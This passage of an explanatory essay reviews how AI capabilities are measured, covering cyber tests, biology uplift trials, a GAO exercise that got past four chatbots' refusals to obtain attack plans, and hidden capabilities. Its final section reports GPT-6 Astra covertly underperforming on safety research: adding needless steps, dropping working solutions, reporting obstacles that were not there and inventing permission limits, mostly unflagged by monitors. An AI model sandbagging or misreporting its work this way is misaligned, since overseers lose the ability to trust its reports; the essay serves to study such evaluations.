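It is less clear what the result means for real companies. AISI had removed the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and there were no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block. But AISI used fairly simple software and no human helper, and it called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports. The score is a lower bound on what the models could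 do to Zero Energy, which is in several ways an easier target than a well-run company.

### Claims that AI can't do something

If failures are such weak evidence, claims that "AI can't do X" should be rare and cautious. To check how researchers word these claims, Gringras and Salahshoor started with 112,303 papers from 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574 that tested language models. For the papers whose models they could rate, they used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the median paper is falling further behind by about four points a year.

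Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of their tests, so the audit estimated most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a rated model, the median gap was just 3.5 points. I suspect this is partly because careful authors also use better models and partly because the headline figure is too high.

The wording is the bigger problem. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, although the experiments tested particular models. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models mentioned whether reasoning was switched on. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" can't know that the test used a small, cheap model with no tools and reasoning switched off. Small handicaps like these also compound. If nine choices each reduce a model's performance by 10%, and the losses are independent, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its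 performance. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the experiments with better models, so they can't say how many of the conclusions were wrong.

The most famous recent claim that models lack an ability came from Apple, where Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder beyond a certain point, and giving them the solution method hardly helped. Many newspapers took this as proof that the models don't really reason.

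Alex Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, naming the chatbot Claude Opus as a co-author. He made three objections:

- The models had to write out every move, and n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At ten tokens a move, 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Some models had even written that they were stopping because the list was too long.
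- In another puzzle, about getting people across a river, some of the larger versions have no solution, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models got it right.

Lawsen later said that he had begun the piece as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The objection about length doesn't cover all of Apple's results, because, as Marcus replied, models were already failing at 8 disks, which take only 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, July 2025) repeated the experiments and confirmed that models stumbled at around 8 disks even when they could work in stages. But the models easily solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs of people when a solution existed.

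Apple had therefore found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure by hand without a mistake. Part of the sharp collapse also comes from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the ten-step task. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle with 8 disks 77% of the time, with 10 disks 36% of the time, and with 15 disks practically never. The experiment couldn't support the general claim about reasoning, and certainly not a claim about danger, because somebody who wants the moves for 15 disks will ask the model for a program that generates them.

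### What outside testers can establish

People outside the companies have very different levels of access to a model. With an ordinary subscription, a tester can prove that the public product does something and measure how often it happens under the conditions they try. This is valuable evidence about the product, but when the product fails to do something, the cause could be the model itself, its training to refuse, a classifier or a hidden instruction, and the company may change any of these overnight.

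*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three deeper levels of access. With black-box access before release, testers still see only the model's inputs and outputs, but the company may give them a helpful-only version, switch off the classifiers and show them the full written reasoning. METR had roughly this level of access to GPT-5.6 Sol. With it, testers can usually tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it.

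Grey-box access also lets testers see some of the model's internals, read the probability of each possible next token, and train the model further on their own data. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, testers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, but the token probabilities can reveal it far sooner. White-box access lets testers inspect and change any part of the model, including its internal activity while it runs. This can expose abilities that no prompt brings out.

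Time limits testing at every level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they have little time to find out why the model failed one, build better tools and try again.

With open weights, anyone can do all of this for as long as they like, and others can repeat the work on exactly the same model, which makes open models the best ones to study. But attackers then have the same access as testers, as Barnett and Thiergart observe. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones in hacking. Results from open models can therefore give a rough idea of what closed models could do some months earlier, but they can't rule out any capability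 in today's closed models.

### When a failed test can rule something out

When a model fails a test, the result can support a limited conclusion, such as that a criminal group with $10,000 could not use the model to take over a network like the one in the test within the next six months, though nobody can show that a model will never do something under any circumstances. Barnett and Thiergart accept such limited conclusions in principle for misuse, provided that the testers are better than the attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. In 2024, they doubted that existing tests met that standard.

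To meet this standard, testers should have removed the model's refusals and found no sign that it was holding back. They should have given it better tools, more computing power and more skilled help than the attacker could get, and tried further training if the attacker could do that too. Scores should have stopped rising well before the budget ran out. The tests should include enough separate tasks and attempts to rule out even a low success rate that an attacker could raise to a high one by trying repeatedly.

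The test also needs a positive control, meaning a person or another model that passes it. Otherwise, the model may have failed only because the task is impossible, as some of Apple's river puzzles were. Running the whole procedure on models already known to have the ability would show how often it misses that ability. If it misses one time in twenty, an expert who thought beforehand that the model had a 50% chance of having the ability should lower that to about 5% after a failed test.

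Finally, the test should be no harder than the real thing, because failing an easy test is better evidence that a model lacks the ability. Zero Energy had no defenders, and the models started further inside the network than AISI intended. That makes Sol's failure more convincing, though it is also a reason for caution about Astra's success. The two Astra models serve as the positive control, since they show that the test can be passed, and the safeguards were off, so they don't explain Sol's failure. The evidence falls short on elicitation, because AISI acknowledged that better software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. It is therefore fair to conclude that Sol, left to itself in that set-up, can't reliably take over a network like Zero Energy, but not that a skilled hacker couldn't do it with Sol's help.

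Conclusions like this go out of date. In September 2026, the testing company Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Less than three months later, the same model was taking over Zero Energy, another hardened target. Developers can test again when better tools appear and restrict a closed model if the answer changes, but they can't take back a model's weights once they have released them.

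## How to measure what a person can do with a chatbot's help

A model might help a skilled hacker take over a network even if it can't do so alone. It might also answer virology questions well but be little use to someone who has never worked in a lab. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people by giving the same task to some people with the model and others without it. The best-known trials are about biology.

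### The design of an uplift trial

When the outcome is success or failure, a trial produces two proportions, which researchers can compare by division or by subtraction:

> risk ratio = p₁ / p₀, and risk difference = p₁ − p₀

p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model, and p₀ is the share who succeed without it. Statisticians use "risk" to mean the chance of any outcome, including a success. Headlines tend to give the ratio p₁/p₀, but a higher ratio can mean fewer additional successes. If a model raises success from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3, but only two more people in a hundred can do the task. An increase from 30% to 60% gives a ratio of only 2, though thirty more people in a hundred can do it.

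The participants should resemble the people one is worried about. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (LLM stands for large language model), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory methods. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in the biology part had passed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but had not finished a degree in the life sciences. Neither trial can show how much a model would help a working virologist.

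The comparison group normally uses the internet without AI. This is now harder to arrange because search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked those answers and all known chatbots, and banned participants from asking for help on forums. A comparison group can instead use an older or rival model, but then the trial measures only the new model's marginal risk. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a small trial comparing the company's open-weight model Beam with Kimi K3, another open model. Each group had ten novices, and most of them scored zero on the planning task, so the trial had little chance of revealing a difference between the models.

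Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A trial with safeguards measures the product, including its refusals, while a trial without them measures what people could get from the model without restrictions. Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the companies' classifiers switched off.

The better trials assign people to groups at random, so the groups don't differ systematically in talent or experience. Their judges don't know who had the model. Their researchers publish the analysis plan before they see the results, so they can't pick whichever measure gave the most striking result.

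### Models against virologists

By early 2025, models were outscoring virologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a post for METR by one of the organisers of Hong's trial. The usual test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives the model's score as 56% and the experts' average as 22.1%. The experts' average is low because the questions are hard and specialised.

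Agents also do well on computer work that supports a laboratory. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and getting past DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. The researchers then ran scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini on a real robot in three experiments, and the robot assembled the intended DNA. A robot can replace some of the manual skill that a beginner lacks, though the beginner would still need access to one.

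When models still scored below experts, developers could cite the scores as evidence of low risk. That argument no longer works, as the METR post points out, but a high score doesn't show that the risk is high. An expert wrote each question, choosing the relevant facts and putting them in the right terms. A beginner with a dying cell culture has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to tell the chatbot, judge whether its advice makes sense, and then carry it out by hand.

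### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots, then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

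The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring an amount of RNA. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not the method, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The cell, DNA and virus tasks made up the core sequence, which stands in for the work of building a virus from its genetic code.

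Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. After the study, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing virus because they had supplied too little DNA for people to reach the original one. They didn't yet know which results belonged to which group, so the change shouldn't have favoured either.

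The chatbots seem to have helped most with keeping cells alive. In that task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but leaving out the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The researchers also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one positive result is only modest evidence.

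The researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the comparison group completed the step. The chatbots helped people start the tasks and get further, though people usually didn't finish.

The chat records suggest why. The chatbots gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for the cell task, but in the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten participants with chatbots never uploaded a photo, although that is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. People who used the chatbots more did no better in the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

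Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It treats the tasks as related, so each task's result informs the estimates for the others, and it accounts for differences in participants' ability. Using this model, they estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that chatbots help at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less trustworthy than the planned comparison. Still, it uses far more of the data, and a modest benefit fits the step-by-step records.

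### What the trial could have missed

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish the core sequence, and a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With those figures, 150 people would have been roughly enough. The actual success rates were so low that the trial had much less power than its organisers intended.

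Suppose that chatbots really double the chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The normal approximation, which treats the difference between the groups as following a bell curve, gives

> SE = √(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 77) = 0.048
>
> power = Φ((0.132 − 0.066) / 0.048 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.27) = 0.39

where SE is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference, Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, and 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. A trial of this size would therefore detect a doubling about four times in ten. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is more suitable for small counts but also more cautious, and with that test the figure falls to about three times in ten. Their own calculation gives 36% for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect.

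Of the nine people who finished, four had chatbots and five did not. This split is more informative than the verdict "not significant". If chatbots made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and this split would occur about 25% of the time. If chatbots doubled the success rate, about two in three finishers should come from the chatbot group, and this split would occur about 10% of the time. The result is therefore about 2.4 times as likely with no effect as with a doubling. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of 29%. A fivefold effect would have produced this split less than 1% of the time.

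The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virus-builders, but it does not rule out that they doubled beginners' success rate. It also measured how often people succeed without AI, which specialists had disagreed about.

Active Site provided a complete laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, whereas real attackers would also have to equip a laboratory, obtain the materials and keep the work secret. But the trial may understate the danger in other ways, because the participants could work only in the sessions, many made little use of the chatbots, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

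### Written plans, bench work and weapons

Results from computer-based tasks look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve in silico, meaning on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat the experts on three of the four sets that experts also attempted. The models' ordinary safeguards did not prevent this.

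AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a similar result for written protocols, the detailed instructions for an experiment. Non-experts who used models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus from its genetic material as those who used only the internet.

Earlier trials found little benefit. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. At about the same time the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks with or without a model. Gupta and colleagues report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, and a comparison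 of 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect. Still, the two studies helped spread the idea that a chatbot adds nothing to a search engine.

The Amazon trial, published in July 2026, is much bigger, with 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon. Some wrote an attack plan with a model that Amazon had not yet released, some used a search engine, and some used a search engine and then revised their plan with the model. Experts who didn't know which tools had been used graded every plan at least four times. They found no material uplift in biology. Only the radiological plans met the standard for it, and they no longer did after Amazon trained the model further and updated its filters.

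An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. This strict rule prevents false alarms but will also miss some real effects, so a finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out a real improvement.

| Trial | Participants | What they produced | Result with a model |
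|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| AISI, 2025 | Novices | Virus-recovery protocols | Feasible almost 5 times as often |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Answers to computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Success about 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |
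| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices, four weapon types | Attack plans | No material uplift in biology |

A model can supply most of a written answer by itself, so a large gain on written tests is unsurprising. Laboratory work also takes dexterity, a trained eye and the ability to recover from a failed experiment. An attacker must also make enough of the agent, spread it effectively and avoid arrest. No ethical trial can test whether an attack would succeed, so Gupta and colleagues had experts make informed guesses about the plans' chances of success.

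If a model helps four times as many people write a workable plan, four times as many will finish the work only if those who needed the model are as good at laboratory work as those who didn't. They probably aren't. In an invented example, 10 novices in 100 can write a workable protocol without a model and 40 can with one. If five of the original ten have the patience and skill to carry theirs out, but only two of the extra 30 do, the number who finish rises from five to seven. A written test would then show a fourfold gain and a laboratory test a 1.4-fold gain, without the two results conflicting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against comparing written and laboratory estimates directly and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

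### Help for people who are already trained

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts matters more for the worst risks, and will come first. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and can spot a wrong answer, so the model only has to supply what is missing, such as knowledge of a neighbouring speciality. A novice needs help with everything, including problems a chatbot can't solve.

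Experts are much rarer than novices, however, and the most able have the least to gain in relative terms. The danger from each group depends on how many of its members want to cause a catastrophe and how much the model raises each one's chance of success. For example, raising one malicious expert's chance from 20% to 30% adds as much expected harm as raising the chances of 1,000 malicious novices from 0.01% to 0.02% each. Nobody knows the real numbers, but an uplift too small for any trial of novices to detect could matter as much as an obvious one among experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds two more groups: organised teams that can pool their skills, and insiders who can already get past a laboratory's controls.

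Developers have begun to run trials with trained biologists. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported on biologists with doctorates who wrote virology protocols with help from its models. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the card's risk evaluations, those who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, those who used the older Opus 4.6 made 6.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. But those who used the still older Opus 4.5 made 5.6. Unless Opus 4.6 was a worse assistant than Opus 4.5, a difference of about one error between groups may be noise, so the advantage of Mythos Preview is less certain than it looks.

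To test Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models, and had each pair design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all the pairs with one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. The pairs worked for 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

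If specialist knowledge made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the non-specialists would happen by chance one time in five, so the outcome fits Anthropic's reading. But every pair had the model, so we can't tell whether the specialists would have won without it. The figure of 72.5 days is also an estimate rather than a measurement. The result is still concerning because it suggests that one capable biologist with a model might do work that used to require a rare specialist.

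In another exercise, five teams of three non-experts used the same model to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. People's own reports of uplift are poor evidence. During the Active Site trial, participants without chatbots became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them, while those who had chatbots became less convinced that theirs helped.

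Trials with experts are hard to run well. Experts vary more in skill than novices do, since one may be a virologist with twenty years' experience and another a recent graduate, and chance can easily put the best people in one group. Experts are also scarce, and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1, urges the company to run larger human trials and to work with third parties.

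### The Government Accountability Office's test

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, posed as ordinary users to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for the investigation, and GAO published it on 18 November 2026 as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), GAO tested the consumer models available at the time, including Gemini 3 Flash and models from the GPT-5 series.

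GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. All four refused some requests, but the investigators bypassed the refusals and obtained a plan from each in less than 12 hours. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, all four suggested a location and three suggested a time. GAO did not publish its prompts or say which chatbot wrote which plan.

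The investigators then checked what they safely could through research, site visits and expert interviews, and called the plans "largely viable". A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosive devices would detonate. The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date when the expected event was not taking place. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, said the two chatbots that planned bombings did not hallucinate. His claim seems to conflict with the wrong attack date, because only the bomb plans gave exact dates.

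Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no comparison group and so had not measured uplift, and that the chatbots couldn't be compared because GAO had used different scenarios. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed that the chatbots couldn't be ranked and that it had run too few tests for statistical significance. OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not clearly separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. All four companies said that their products had improved since the spring.

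The test is strong evidence about safeguards. The investigators beat the safeguards of all four products, and a single success is enough to show that a determined user could do so. If a product's safeguards fail against a team like GAO's with probability p, the chance of four failures in four independent tests is p⁴, which is below 5% unless p is at least 47%. So the safeguards of popular chatbots in spring 2026 probably failed against such a team about half the time or more. This should not have surprised anybody, because GAO had concluded before the tests, in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), that no current system was immune to misuse.

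The safeguards had some effect. One company told GAO that of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected to something safer. Such obstacles may be enough to stop an impulsive or unskilled person, and GAO acknowledged that the time needed could depend on the user's experience. The test also didn't cover biology, where Anthropic uses some of its strictest classifiers, so we can't judge from it how well those work.

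OpenAI later sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them and offered safer alternatives. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't repeat the test, because GAO's investigators changed their approach whenever a chatbot refused. OpenAI used a fixed list of prompts that the investigators had written for a different model.

The test is very weak evidence about uplift. Cybernews reports that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but nobody measured how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. GAO replied to Anthropic that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, so it is unclear how much the chatbots contributed.

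The Amazon trial shows why the comparison matters. In 19% of the biology cases they rated, experts judged the model's instruction to be as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Yet the plans people made with the model's help were not materially better than those of people with a search engine. Someone who saw only the model's best answers would probably have expected a large uplift.

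GAO could have made a proper comparison without much difficulty. It could have given the same task to two groups of investigators, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and had experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If 40% of people could produce a viable plan in 12 hours with a search engine and 80% could with a chatbot, about 20 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference roughly four times out of five. Until someone runs such a trial, we can't tell from the GAO report whether a chatbot would save a terrorist months or only an afternoon.

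### Safeguards on closed and open models

Fable 5 hands some requests over to a weaker model, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this makes the product unusable for professional biology research.

The usual measure of a chatbot's safeguards is the share of harmful requests it refuses. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) argues that this measure is too coarse. A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and the figure doesn't show which layer of safeguards stopped a request or whether an answer with parts removed still gives away the important information. A better test would run the same uplift trial with the safeguards on and with them off. The difference between the results would show how much help the safeguards prevent, and the same trial could measure how much legitimate work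 they obstruct.

Refusal rates are also a poor measure of what a persistent user can get from a chatbot. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects an average of 88.9% of harmful requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 harmful requests would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one answer. Attempts aren't independent, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but the calculation shows why developers of closed models also monitor whole conversations and suspend accounts.

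The developer of an open model can't do either of those things once people have downloaded it. Users can also retrain the model, so its refusals offer little protection against anyone with some technical skill. The relevant trial for an open model therefore turns the safeguards off and lets participants train the model further. For a closed model, both versions of the trial matter, because the result with safeguards off shows how much depends on keeping the safeguards in place and preventing theft of the weights.

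Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. If open models are 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a closed model's safeguards keep a new ability from the public for roughly that long. The delay is useful if governments and companies use it to build other defences, such as better screening of DNA orders.

The timing of the evidence also matters more for open models. The METR post proposes running large uplift trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any one model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. Companies launched four new leading models while it was running. The post accepts that a developer might release a closed model before the next trial, as long as it could tighten the safeguards if the result was bad. The developer of an open model would need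 the result before release. But companies usually leave only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and Active Site's laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

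## How to judge the claim that a model has hidden capabilities

Uplift trials and capability tests measure only what a model does during testing, so someone who distrusts a reassuring result can always say that the dangerous abilities are hidden. "Hidden" can mean four things: nobody has found the right way to draw the ability out, safeguards stop the public from using it, the developer has it in an unreleased model, or the model is concealing it. There is good evidence that the first three happen, partly because developers disclose it. The evidence on concealment is newer and much harder to interpret.

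### Untapped and blocked abilities

Models often have abilities that nobody has drawn out. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows with only better tools and more attempts, and it had not been concealing anything. Companies can also find such abilities more easily than their customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their own models as the public does. That is a loose guess, but even a much smaller ratio would let a company get results from a public model that subscribers never see.

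Developers often announce the abilities that their safeguards block. Thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it sells to the public, meets its Critical threshold for hacking. It is easy to check whether a blocked ability exists, because people with vetted access can use it, and so can anyone who gets past the safeguards.

### Models the public can't use

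In 2026, developers disclosed a good deal about models they had not released. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms, so they could fix flaws in widely used software before attackers exploited them. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether.

Companies also hold models back for behaving badly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that only some of its staff could use. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways its existing tests had not caught, and built new tests and better monitoring during the pause. OpenAI later dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex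 tasks but worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable at explaining what it had done.

The most detailed outside look at unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent internal models. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is a variant of Model 3, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is the same model with stricter safeguards, so when it came out, the public was about one model behind the company, with a model that had finished training two or three months earlier.

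A delay of that length matters more when progress is fast. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a two-month delay covers as much progress as nearly four months did before. thezvi notes that an earlier estimate, made before the newest internal models, was about 1.7, and argues that these models rule out a single jump in April followed by ordinary progress. The two estimates are well within each other's margin of error, so they don't show a sudden break between the public models and the internal ones.

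METR also found evidence against the most dramatic version of the claim, in which a company secretly has an AI that improves itself without help. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, quote METR's understanding that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. Users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But people are poor judges of how much a chatbot helps them, as the Active Site trial showed, and METR found these estimates hard to interpret.

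Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argues that publishing the details would have shown other companies how to go faster. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable one for the other developers. Readers can reasonably assume that the leading companies are a few months ahead of their own products, but nobody has produced the evidence needed to claim that one of them is years ahead.

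### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

Researchers call it sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, when a model covertly does worse on a task than it could. For years the clearest examples came from experiments in which researchers had told or trained a model to do this. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which describes a case that nobody had set up.

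The first complaints came on 20 August. Staff found that when GPT-6 Astra helped with safety research, it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes a researcher who was studying how models sabotage work. The project made no progress with Astra for days, then moved quickly with a different model.

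To test the suspicion, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair had the same technical content, but their variable and function names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

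Refusals explain only a little of Astra's six-point gap. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded the sessions in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also excluded those in which Astra decided in its written reasoning to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every session in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt in its reasoning. So the poor work was associated with doubts about the task, even when Astra never wrote that it would act on them. This doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work. Astra may have expressed doubts mainly on the most sensitive tasks, in which case removing those sessions also removed the tasks where the two versions differed most.

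The same thing happened in ordinary use at OpenAI, though rarely in an explicit form. Astra's reasoning contained a decision to secretly withhold help in 0.25% of the safety requests and 0.11% of the capabilities requests that employees made in Codex, the company's coding tool. Someone who read the reasoning behind 300 safety requests would have a 47% chance of finding no such case. thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI thinks the 0.25% may be a lower bound, because most of the gap in the matched tasks remained in sessions with no written decision. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions that staff had complained about.

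The cause is still unclear. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reward training. On one test, a grader used in that training gave quiet withholding a higher score than open refusal or complete work, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was responsible. OpenAI also found that one set of example answers made the model more likely to invent permission limits and to stop work on safety grounds. The gap disappeared when researchers took the finished model and subtracted the weight changes this set had produced. That result doesn't identify the cause, because training on the set did not reproduce the whole problem and subtracting weights is not a normal part of training.

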